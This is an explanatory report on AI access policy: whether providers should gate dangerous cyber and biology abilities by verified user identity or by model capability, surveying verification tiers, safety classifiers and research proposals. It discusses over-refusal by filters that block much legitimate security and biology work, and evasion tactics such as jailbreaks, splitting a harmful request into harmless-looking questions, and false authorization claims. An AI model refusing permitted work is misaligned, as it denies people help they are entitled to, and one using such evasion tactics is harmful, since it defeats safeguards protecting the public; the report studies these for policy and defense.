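# Should access to frontier AI depend on who the user is or on what the model can do?

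## What does it mean to decide access by identity or by capability?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run them on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Some of the models' abilities are dual use, meaning they can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, often through the same request. The most familiar example is finding flaws in software, and another is some biological research. A company that sells such a model must decide who may use these abilities. It can set one rule for everyone based on how dangerous the ability is, or it can check who its users are and allow some of them more than others.

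Suppose two people send a model the same file and ask it to find vulnerabilities in the code. One maintains the program, a free library that thousands of companies build into their products, and wants to fix its flaws before anyone abuses them. The other wants to break into those companies and steal their customer records. Both want the most useful list of flaws the model can produce. The model can't tell them apart from the request, because the library's source code is public and anyone could send the file. OpenAI used almost the same request in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) to explain why it had begun to check the identity of security researchers. It conceded that restrictions meant to prevent harm "have historically created friction for good-faith work".

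Under capability-based access, the provider considers only how dangerous an ability is, and releases it to everyone, blocks it for everyone or delays it for everyone. The maintainer and the thief then get the same answer. Under identity-based access, what users may do depends on who the provider has verified them to be and what work they do. If the check works, the provider can give the maintainer the list and refuse the thief.

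### What a provider can go on

A provider can base an access rule on four kinds of information: what the model can do, what a request contains, who the user is, and how the user has behaved.

Providers measure what a model can do before they release it. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's method in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Researchers build a set of tasks that stand in for a dangerous skill, set the score at which misuse becomes plausible, and run the model on the tasks. They argue that the developer needs to add special restrictions only if the model scores above that threshold.

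Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models gives an example of such a judgment. The company sorts models into two levels of cyberattack risk. A model at the lower level gives meaningful help with known techniques but still needs people to complete a large operation. A model at the upper level runs whole operations alone and develops new methods of attack. In one test, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1, a model it reserves for vetted users, a set of known crashes in an old version of Firefox and asked it for an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to take control of the software. The model produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5. The test left out the browser's sandbox and some other defenses, so the count overstates the threat to a real Firefox user. Although Anthropic placed the model at the lower level, it judged that the model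 was nearing the upper one and chose to add safeguards to the public version.

How dangerous a model's ability is also depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic included this factor in a July 2026 draft scale for grading jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model past its safeguards. On that scale, a jailbreak that got a model to find the software flaw Log4Shell would have rated as serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find it then. It would rate zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

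Developers use two main tools to act on the content of a request. The first is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline certain requests; OpenAI gives stealing credentials as an example. The second is a safety classifier, a separate automated filter that screens requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it classifies as dangerous. Claude Fable 5.1, the version of Anthropic's September model that anyone can buy, has a two-stage classifier system. A small probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A second language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the system uses both results to determine whether to block. On most interfaces, users whose requests are blocked get an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, an older, weaker model, instead of a refusal.

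Anthropic trains these classifiers to distinguish four categories of cybersecurity request:

- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware, offer attackers far more than they offer defenders, the people and organizations that protect systems.
- High-risk dual use covers the daily work of professional testers, including breaking into systems with permission and writing exploits.
- Low-risk dual use leans toward defense, for example finding flaws that other tools can already find.
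- Benign use includes debugging, patching and analyzing logs.

These categories blur into each other, so Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some harmless requests (false positives) as a "safety margin". At the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all customers, and the share is presumably much higher for a security team.

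The content of a request can sometimes serve as a rough proxy for the user's identity. Fable 5.1 lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities, but its classifiers block the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies ship most commercial software. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code of what they protect, while someone who has only the binary is more often an attacker. But this inference can be wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that people sometimes have innocent reasons to examine a binary. A thief can also read a free library's source code as easily as its maintainer can, so under this rule both senders of the opening request get their list.

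Anthropic found no such stand-in for the high-risk category. The company wrote in July that the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization." A user can state this in the prompt, but a thief can claim to be the maintainer. The model is in a poor position to judge such claims. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did.

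The provider therefore has to check users outside the conversation. It borrows banking's know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a business establishes a customer's identity and line of work before serving them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a guide for applicants, tells individuals to have a government photo ID ready and warns that the company may ask for a live selfie. Organizations also supply their legal name, address and registration number. Every applicant describes the security work they do, because a passport doesn't show its holder's profession.

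After granting access, a provider can observe a user's conduct. Shah and colleagues suggest restricting users who often trigger safety monitors, and Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw a verified user's access if it sees activity that violates its policies. Monitoring conduct requires records, and in June Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly because an attacker can split a job into many requests that each look harmless. This policy conflicts with zero data retention, under which the provider does not store a customer's prompts and answers, and Anthropic has since made exceptions for some customers. Providers can also restrict unverified users for their conduct, but this is less effective because someone who loses an anonymous account may open another.

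### Four ways to release an ability

From these four kinds of information providers have built four release policies.

| Release policy | Who can use the ability | What the provider goes on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to all, with filters | Every customer, except where a filter steps in | Ability, content | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Withheld from all | Nobody | Ability, content | Help with extortion or denial-of-service attacks |
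| Hand-picked partners | Organizations the provider selects | Ability, identity | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| Open to anyone who passes a check | Applicants who meet the stated requirements | Ability, identity, conduct | Claude Mythos 5.1, from October 2026 |

Releasing a model to everyone with filters and withholding an ability from everyone are both capability-based, since neither depends on who is asking. The two overlap in practice because the provider withholds a dangerous skill by blocking requests that call on it, while the skill stays in the model. Deleting the skill would be cleaner, but Shah and colleagues report that such "unlearning" has so far been technically elusive and may damage useful abilities as well.

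The two identity-based policies differ in who starts the process. With hand-picked partners, the provider chooses whom to approach, and a maintainer it has never heard of may have no way to ask for access. In a verified-access program, the provider publishes its requirements, takes applications, and gives users who pass its checks a more capable or less restricted model. Companies usually call such a program "trusted access".

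Anthropic has applied most of these policies to one class of models within a year. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, through Project Glasswing. On June 9 it released Fable 5 to the public with the new classifiers, and Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to its partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed on September 1. In October Anthropic added Mythos 5.1 to a verification program that companies and individuals can apply to.

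Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 illustrate the difference between the two kinds of rule most clearly, because they have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes them as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers intervened so consistently on offensive cyber tasks that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like the older Opus 4.8, while the same weights without safeguards produced the 245 Firefox exploits. Outside the restricted fields, the difference nearly disappears. For the current pair, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a benchmark of scientific work, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. Strangers and vetted users therefore pay for the same model, but the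 access rule limits what strangers can do with it.

Vetting lifts only some safeguards at a time, since a user verified as a virologist, for example, has not shown a need to write exploits. Anthropic runs separate programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and it designed its first biology program to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards while leaving the cyber safeguards in place.

### How the rules combine

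Most real systems mix the two kinds of rule. They restrict access to a model when its capabilities cross a threshold, then use identity to decide who can use it.

The maintainer and the thief now each have a list of possible flaws in the library, and both ask the model to confirm that one of them is exploitable. Anthropic's tests have shown that the model is good at this, so the company has added a classifier, which may well stop both requests on Fable 5.1. The maintainer can then apply for verification. The program is divided into tiers, each with its own permitted tasks, entry requirements and security rules. The entry tier covers the validation of vulnerabilities, and its intended users include open-source maintainers. The thief must either remain subject to the classifier or deceive the verification check. Approval would not entitle the maintainer to help with extortion, which Anthropic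 prohibits in every tier.

The choice between identity and capability matters most for high-risk dual use, because Anthropic intends to allow benign work for everyone and prohibited work for no one. Its position on high-risk dual use has changed with the tools available to it. In July it expected to block high-risk requests on Fable 5 "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors", so the capability-based rule was a temporary substitute for an identity-based one that was not ready.

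Anthropic also sells a product that avoids the choice between identity and capability. Claude Security scans a customer's code and proposes patches for a person to review. It ran on Mythos 5.1 from September and was open to all of the company's enterprise customers. The product confines the restricted model to a defensive task, so those customers can benefit from the model without direct access to it.

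### Where the idea came from

The idea behind these arrangements predates the models. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers consider how people should be able to interact with an AI system, not only which parts of it to publish. He compared such access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. His early example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered to approved users through an online interface. He also pointed to laboratories that print DNA to order and must screen their customers' orders.

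Shevlane distinguished controls built into the software from controls built into the procedure for getting access. To keep a language model from giving medical diagnoses, a developer could remove medical text from the model's training data, or it could vet users and turn away those who want it for diagnosis. In this report's terms, the first method is capability-based and the second is identity-based. Both methods fail if users have their own copy of the model, since they can retrain it or pass it on. Shevlane therefore preferred models that stay on the developer's servers, where the developer can also remove an ability that turns out to be unsafe. None of the rules described above can be enforced on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

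In *Position Paper*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (December 2024) called for "Model Access Governance" as a separate field. They divided each access decision into three parts: which group gets access, to which aspect of a model (such as its outputs or weights), and with what permissions (such as querying or retraining it). They warned that too little caution could spread dangerous models that no one can recall, while too much could delay safety research and concentrate power in a few hands. They also complained that, with a few exceptions, there was no empirical evidence for weighing these risks against each other.

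## How do today's verified-access programs work?

In 2025, OpenAI began requiring organizations to verify their identity before their developers could use its latest models. These first identity checks did not loosen the models' ordinary safeguards. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, the research firm Forrester expected developers to need a government photo ID from a permitted country and proof that they belonged to the organization. Forrester guessed that OpenAI's reasons included blocking malicious developers, enforcing usage limits, protecting the models from theft, and identifying who sent any dangerous prompt that got past the filters.

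### How the programs grew

Verified users first got extra access on February 5, 2026, when OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The company warned that its new monitors might interrupt developers and security professionals while it was still adjusting the system. Trusted Access was meant to reduce these interruptions for people doing legitimate security work. Teams that wanted a still more permissive model could only express interest in a second, invitation-only program.

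Anthropic started Project Glasswing in early April with a much smaller group of roughly 50 organizations, which used Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code for flaws. On June 2, Anthropic announced about 150 more in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They came from over 15 countries and added industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare.

Anthropic chose these partners by how much damage an attack on them could do. For most of the newcomers, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion favors companies whose code many others depend on and leaves out a small clinic or a freelance bug hunter, however trustworthy. Anthropic did not think 200 partners were enough, and predicted in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need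 the most advanced cyber tools.

OpenAI opened its program much wider shortly after Glasswing began. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), which OpenAI published on April 14, said the program was scaling up, with a goal of reaching thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the change as a shift in emphasis from restricting what the models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

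The two companies also gave verified users different things. Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards around a model without changing its weights, as it later did with Mythos 5.1. OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and released it with the April expansion. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* described it as a version of GPT-5.4 that was less likely to refuse legitimate security work. Its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was released to a limited group in May, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). The full version followed in June, with OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026).

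Daybreak is OpenAI's line of security products. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 10, 2026), OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, based on the two points at which a request could fail. Filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading general model at the time, might block the request before an answer appeared, or the model itself might refuse. Daybreak Blue removed the filters, and Daybreak Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less often.

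OpenAI tested the difference on requests for advanced offensive work, such as bypassing a login or linking several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. One request was for a tool to get past the prompts of Keychain, Apple's password store, and decrypt the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. GPT-5.6 Sol refused it even with Daybreak Blue, as did the older GPT-5.5-Cyber.

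Blue approval made almost no difference for this kind of work. But OpenAI drew the requests from the offensive side of cybersecurity, so the test doesn't measure how much Blue helps someone who analyzes malware or investigates a break-in.

Much of the benefit of the Red model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, was that it would agree to do the work. It wasn't always more skilled than OpenAI's other models. Poireault (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, reported that it beat them at every task, but OpenAI's own results were more mixed. The model did better in one test of turning known flaws into working exploits, but worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding vulnerabilities and writing them up. It also trailed on a harder exploit test under the standard step limit.

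Google launched its own program, Fairwind, in September. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* described the members as a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security partners. ThreatCluster's *Google Launches Fairwind Program with Advanced Cyber AI Models* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, reported over 650 members.

Like Glasswing, Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives priority to organizations that many people depend on, including governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services. Some partners also get Gemini models built for cybersecurity, which they can run inside CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and patching vulnerabilities. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that by November Google had also begun to offer vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon, one of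 its frontier models, without cyber guardrails.

On October 6 Anthropic replaced the single level of access in its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. The program had previously covered only Opus and Sonnet models, which are less capable than Mythos. Every tier now includes Mythos, so a security team without an invitation to Glasswing could apply for a model of the same class.

GPT-6 Cyber followed on November 5, when OpenAI released it to a select group of Red customers and said the rest would get it over the following weeks. On November 30, OpenAI's guide still required a separate approval for the model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as finding and confirming exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. Shao reported that OpenAI's researchers had used it to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software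 of many servers. That was more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's spending on the program also grew. In February it committed $10 million in credits to cyber defense, and by November OpenAI's *Daybreak* offered $1 billion in subsidized access over six months. State and local governments, critical infrastructure operators, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers could register their interest.

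### The cyber tiers in December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both separate defensive work from authorized attacks. Defensive work includes responding to break-ins, taking malware apart, writing rules that detect intruders, and confirming that reported flaws are real. Authorized attacks include penetration testing, in which testers break into a system with its owner's permission, and red teaming, in which they imitate a real attacker over a whole operation. The table is based on the guides both companies publish for applicants.

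| Tier | Work it is meant for | Who may apply | Seats | Models with relaxed safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, detection, confirming vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | No default limit; individual access covers one person | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing and red teaming, exploit and attack-tool development | Organizations | 75 | Same as Defense Access |
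| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organizations | 25 | Same as Defense Access |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Code review, malware analysis, detection, incident response, checking patches | Adults, companies and governments | None stated | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced authorized security testing, controlled vulnerability research | Organizations | None stated | Blue's models, GPT-6 Astra, the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models, GPT-5.6-Cyber |
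| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber approval | The most advanced Red work | Organizations that already have Red | None stated | Red's models and GPT-6 Cyber |

Anthropic gives every tier the same models but varies which tasks they will do. A bug hunter with a Pro subscription can use Mythos 5.2 after verification, but must buy extra usage credits. OpenAI varies both the tasks and the models. An individual with Daybreak Blue gets reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older models, but can use GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's newest flagship, only with the same safeguards as the general public.

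This rule has exceptions. Blue users whose employer also has Red approval can get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models. In November, Shao reported, OpenAI was also widening an early test of Astra for defensive work, and that test included individual researchers. OpenAI generally asks for stronger credentials for more capable models, so its identity rule also depends on what the model can do.

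In both programs, access expands most between the defensive tier and the offensive one. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of 50 cybersecurity tasks. Without verification, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they still blocked 46. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as without safeguards.

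On those tasks, the filters no longer constrain a Red Team user, so any remaining control has to come from the vetting, the contract and the monitoring. An independent researcher can't take this step at either company. In August, OpenAI still described both of its tiers as available to approved individuals. By late November, according to OpenAI, individuals could no longer apply for Red, although some may have it as an exception.

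Few organizations need Specialized Access. Anthropic says organizations with this access test systems such as flight operating systems, power grids and the networks that transfer money between banks. Anthropic expects most operators to need only the defensive tier, so running a power grid alone doesn't qualify a company. Applicants must show that they have authority to test such systems and explain which tasks they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic and the US government review each application together.

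The seat limits apply to people, so a bank with thousands of engineers can give Red Team Access to at most 75 of them, all from the team it named in its application. Defense Access can be much broader. On a Team plan, Anthropic's subscription for small groups, approval covers every user in the organization, and the administrator can't restrict it to a few.

Even at the highest level of access, Anthropic forbids the mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops responding), damage in the physical world, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious intent. Most of these bans apply even if the target's owner gives permission. As written, the rules would prevent a company from using Claude to launch a denial-of-service attack on its own systems to test their resistance.

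OpenAI judges use mainly by whether it is authorized. Its policy forbids compromising a system with malicious intent, without permission, or beyond the permission given, so the same technique can be acceptable in one test and a violation in another. OpenAI keeps some safeguards in place for Red users, and nobody may resell Daybreak access or share it with outsiders.

### One firm's path to a working account

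In a hypothetical case, a hospital group hires a penetration-testing firm with twelve testers to attack a copy of the group's patient portal and report how far they get. One tester finds a component with a known flaw and asks Claude Opus 5.5 for an exploit, but the safeguards block the request.

To apply for Red Team Access, the firm's administrator signs in to Anthropic's Verification Portal. The firm has to apply from an Enterprise account or from Claude Console, where developers manage their use of Anthropic's models, because a Team plan can only get Defense Access. It also has to verify itself as a business, since individuals can't enter the Red Team tier. The firm describes its work, submits proof of its trade, such as a testing accreditation, and confirms that it meets the tier's security rules. The administrator can't edit or cancel the application after sending it, and approval will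 cover only the account that applied.

Anthropic aims to decide Red Team applications within two weeks but warns that high demand has slowed reviews. Its target for Defense Access is two days. If the firm qualifies for the lower tier, it gets that access while Anthropic reviews the rest. The testers can then use Claude to confirm flaws in the firm's own systems, though Claude will probably block most offensive work.

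A tester's requests may still fail after approval, because an administrator must first switch the tier on in Claude Console for a particular workspace, a separate area of the account with its own members and settings. Anthropic doesn't allow this in the default workspace, so the administrator creates a new one, adds the testers, turns off the long-lived passwords that software uses to reach the model, and checks that the workspace shows as active. Every administrator of the account takes up a seat, and a firm that goes over 75 seats loses access in all its workspaces until it removes someone.

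The firm also can't use its new access on the hospital's portal yet. Its approval covers security work on its own systems and independent research, but work for clients needs a second approval. Anthropic would treat this job as a managed service, because the firm's staff operate the model and the hospital receives only finished work that they have reviewed. To get the second approval, the firm explains how the service runs and what customers get, and names a company officer who signs off. The review takes about a week. If the firm starts the job without this approval, Anthropic can remove the firm from the program.

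With both approvals, the tester can resend the original request and expect an exploit, although Anthropic warns that its filters still block some permitted work by mistake. The process takes about three weeks if the reviews run one after the other and meet their target times. A firm that applies only after its first blocked request could easily miss the client's deadline.

OpenAI's process begins similarly. Its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* lists an intake form, a business check by the identity-verification company Persona, and then OpenAI's own review. OpenAI decides whether the firm qualifies for Blue, Red or both. An administrator turns on the tier for chosen people or projects. People who use Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, through a ChatGPT account must also turn on Daybreak before sending a request.

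OpenAI suggests testing a new account by asking for a demonstration exploit for a publicly known flaw in React, a common library for building websites, and running it only on a local machine. The request may be refused even if the account has access, because the tester may have picked the wrong model, used a key from another project, or hit a limit that still applies to verified users.

OpenAI's rules, however, are hard to reconcile for this firm, which tests other people's systems. OpenAI restricts Daybreak to a team's own internal work and excludes "externally offered security services". But it also permits tests on systems the user doesn't own if the user has explicit authorization, which the hospital has given.

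OpenAI directs client-facing work to a separate partner program. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* lists Accenture, IBM, PwC and the security company NCC Group among the program's members. The twelve testers would probably have to join it or use OpenAI's models for their clients with the usual safeguards in place.

### Biology

Since a cyber approval leaves the biology safeguards in place, biologists have to go through separate programs, which are built around institutions.

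*Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes one of OpenAI's two main routes, which offers vetted organizations the use of its general models for legitimate work in the life sciences. An applicant has to show who it is and that the research fits its institution's mission. A software company that wanted to study pathogens would therefore have more to explain than a vaccine maker that wanted help with vaccines. The permitted purposes are broad and include drug and vaccine development, genomics, public health, laboratory support and supervised teaching. Approval covers only the activities that the organization described in its application.

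The second route gives access to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for life-science research. It can help a scientist choose a protein to target with a drug, compare candidate molecules or plan the next experiment. According to OpenAI's *Rosalind*, organizations need an eligibility review and approval before they can build the model into their own software. Researchers can also use it through Rosalind Workbench, a preview product that connects the model to scientific tools and data.

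OpenAI divides access similarly in cybersecurity, where it also offers both a general model with fewer refusals and a specialized one. The biology routes, however, are separate rather than successive levels of access. The form for general models directs organizations that need OpenAI's most capable biology models to GPT-Rosalind.

Through Rosalind Biodefense, OpenAI applies the same model to protection against outbreaks and biological attacks. The program supports trusted developers and public-health teams that build tools for early detection, diagnosis, response and medical countermeasures such as vaccines. It accepts a narrower range of purposes than the general biology program, which accepts most legitimate research.

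Anthropic's program was the most closed of these when it began. *Anthropic doubles a science benchmark score with Fable 5.1* (Buntz, 2026) described the Life Sciences Verification Program on September 1 as invitation-only. Anthropic had developed it with the US government, and the first participants, selected American organizations, received Mythos 5.1. The company said it planned to expand access, but it had not yet named the government agency involved, published criteria for joining or given a date for wider applications.

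Scientists outside the program use Fable, whose safeguards pass flagged questions about life-science research to the weaker Claude Opus 5. Anthropic reported that its updated safeguards triggered 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine than the ones it launched with Fable 5. Buntz noted that Anthropic gave only this relative figure, so nobody outside the company could tell how many harmless questions the safeguards still caught. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and virologists who wanted the stronger model could not apply for it.

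## Why decide by who the user is?

The virologists who can't apply for Anthropic's stronger model are affected by a general problem, that the harm from answering a question can depend on who is asking and why. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine designer and someone who wants to alter a virus so that it escapes the immune system both need the answer, and both would type the same words.

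If harm depends on the user as well as the model, a filter that reads only the request is missing relevant information. A strict filter refuses the vaccine designer, and a loose one helps the attacker. Wybitul calls these errors over-refusals and under-refusals. When the requests look alike, adjusting the filter reduces one error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the provider needs more information, and the user's identity and work are obvious candidates. Checking them helps only if verified users are less likely to do harm and a credential is harder to fake than a sentence in a prompt.

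Under-refusals are more dangerous in combination than they look individually. A model would refuse a direct request for help hiding a virus from the immune system, but an attacker can break the request into ordinary biology questions and assemble the answers. Better defenses against jailbreaks don't solve this, because the questions are usually harmless and the attacker doesn't need to trick the filter. Training the model to weigh the user's stated purpose doesn't solve it either, because the attacker can lie about the purpose.

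Anthropic's experience fits the argument. A week before it released Fable 5, Anthropic said that making safeguards both strong and precise was a major challenge, because cybersecurity has helpful and destructive uses. By October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) reported that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work". Anthropic had accepted that its safeguards would refuse many legitimate requests, and it offered verification to the defenders affected.

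OpenAI had made the same case in its announcement of April 14. It wrote that risk "isn't defined by the model alone" but also depends on the user, the signals of trust around them and the access they get. It also argued that safeguards could not wait for a future model to cross a single threshold, because people were already getting stronger cyber performance out of existing models by giving them more computing time and better supporting software. This complicates a rule based only on capability, because a measurement of a model's ability can go out of date even if the model doesn't change.

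OpenAI also did not think it was "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and preferred objective criteria, identity checks and increasingly automated decisions. Anthropic had announced its hand-picked Glasswing partners a week earlier. OpenAI's objection has some force, since a small clinic that no AI company has heard of still has to defend its patient records. But OpenAI is also deciding centrally when it writes the criteria and decides who meets them. In the same announcement, it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers.

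### Checking credentials when the model answers

Wybitul proposes building identity into the safety system. The provider and outside experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk, then choose a credential for each. In his biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.

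The categories would have to be finer than most existing lists, which name whole organisms or compounds. Working with a dangerous pathogen involves obtaining it, growing it, purifying it and running special equipment. Experts would rate how often the knowledge behind each step is used for harmless work and how often for harmful work. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent, because it lists the precursors of weapons as well as the weapons. But for some harmful projects, every piece of knowledge needed may also be indispensable to ordinary research.

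The user proves a credential once, and the system checks it whenever an answer requires it. When the vaccine designer asks about surface proteins, the model begins to answer, and the system places the answer in a high-risk category. It then checks whether the account holds a biosafety certificate. The designer gets the answer if it does; otherwise, the system stops the model and tells the designer which credential would unlock the answer. When the category is unclear, the system can let the model finish, log the exchange and review the answer before sending it.

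The provider could use an ordinary filter to recognize the category. Filters are quick to install, but they are often less capable than the model they monitor because a larger filter would slow every answer. Attackers can exploit this gap in capability. The provider could instead train a separate model for each level of access and leave the restricted knowledge out of the models for lower levels. That would be very robust, but Wybitul considers it impractical because a company might have to maintain dozens of versions.

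His own suggestion is a single model with gated expert modules. The developer would first remove the sensitive knowledge from a model, then train a new model to imitate the result, with a small added module for each category. During this training, virology texts would change only the virology module, so the knowledge would be stored only there. A virology question would switch the module on, and a mechanism outside the model would detect this and check the user's credential. An attacker who kept the module switched off would escape detection but also lose access to the knowledge.

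This design had not been tested. Researchers had published methods for removing knowledge from a model and for steering training into chosen parts of it, but Wybitul described their combination as entirely theoretical. Filters had a track record as general safety tools, but nobody had validated them for sorting answers into these risk categories.

The commercial programs have since tested part of the idea. Anthropic's trial of its tiers, which The Hacker News reported, showed that software can enforce different rules for different accounts. The trial did not examine whether the people behind those accounts deserve their access.

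Wybitul also reported that commercial services charged less than $2 per person for an identity check. He estimated from data on how people use Anthropic's models that even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. But nearly all of that burden would fall on people who work with pathogens.

The burden on legitimate users also depends on which requests require credentials. If the provider asks for them only where it would otherwise refuse, legitimate users can get answers they couldn't get before, and they lose nothing. Asking for them where the model now answers freely can also stop attackers who split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts, but then everyone else who asks those questions has to verify too. Wybitul concedes that some researchers live in countries that don't issue the certificates, and that a record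 linking real names to sensitive questions invites surveillance.

### Choosing which defenders to help

Another proposal from 2025 starts with the defenders. Its authors complained that AI developers judged a cyber capability by its harmful uses and seldom asked whether the defenders who mattered most could use it. They called their alternative differential access, meaning that a developer shapes access to give defenders an advantage over attackers. They described three approaches, which become stricter as the model becomes more dangerous:

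- **Promote access.** For lower-risk abilities, the developer releases the model widely, perhaps with open weights, and encourages defenders to adopt it through early access or subsidies.
- **Manage access.** For medium-risk abilities, the developer checks its customers, controls what each can do and monitors their use. It favors defenders whose work protects other people, such as software suppliers.
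- **Deny by default.** For the most dangerous abilities, only a few closely vetted defenders get access. In the extreme case, only the developer and governments do.

Defenders can benefit even under the strictest approach. For example, a government could keep a powerful system to itself and use it to run test attacks on hospitals or power companies that ask for them. These organizations would learn where they are vulnerable without having access to the model.

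One of the proposal's sample schemes gives security researchers permission for dual-use work. Suppose a developer has a model that can write exploits and wants to reduce the number of flaws in widely used open-source libraries. The developer would look to independent researchers and maintainers, who may run no important systems themselves but whose fixes reach everyone who uses the library. It then considers whether these people can handle the model securely. The model is too risky for a general release, but restricting it to a handful of companies would exclude the people who examine open-source code. The developer therefore chooses managed access, approves many researchers and monitors what they do.

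An approved researcher who suspects a flaw can now have the model write an exploit and run it on a private copy of the library. If the exploit works, the maintainer gets a demonstration of the flaw instead of a guess and can start fixing it. If it fails, the researcher may never send the report, which saves the maintainer the time of investigating it. The same exploit would be useful to a thief, so the scheme depends on the vetting and monitoring.

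Anthropic and OpenAI have not gone this far, since their tiers for exploit development exclude the independent researchers this scheme was designed for.

Differential access also requires the developer to rank defenders by how well they can protect the model and how many people depend on them, which OpenAI said nobody should do centrally. In one of the proposal's examples, small businesses and the general public get no access to a high-risk system. The argument for this ranking is that a small business gains more from a repaired software library than from a model it has no staff to use. That is plausible for shared software, but less convincing for the business's own website, which no one else is likely to inspect.

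### A worked example

Suppose users send a model 100,000 dual-use requests, of which 1,000 are malicious, and a filter stops 95% of the malicious requests and 20% of the legitimate ones. It lets 50 malicious requests through and blocks 19,800 legitimate ones. Although the filter classifies most requests correctly, about 95% of the requests it blocks are legitimate, because legitimate requests far outnumber malicious ones.

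The provider now exempts verified users from the filter. These users send 80% of the legitimate requests but only 10% of the malicious ones. The filter checks the remaining 19,800 legitimate requests and blocks 3,960 of them. All 100 malicious requests from verified users get through, as do 45 of the 900 from everyone else, for a total of 145.

| Rule | Legitimate requests blocked | Malicious requests passed |
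|---|---|---|
| Filter everyone | 19,800 | 50 |
| Filter only unverified users | 3,960 | 145 |
| Serve verified users, refuse everyone else | 19,800 | 100 |
| Filter everyone, but the filter can't tell the two kinds apart | 19,800 | 800 |

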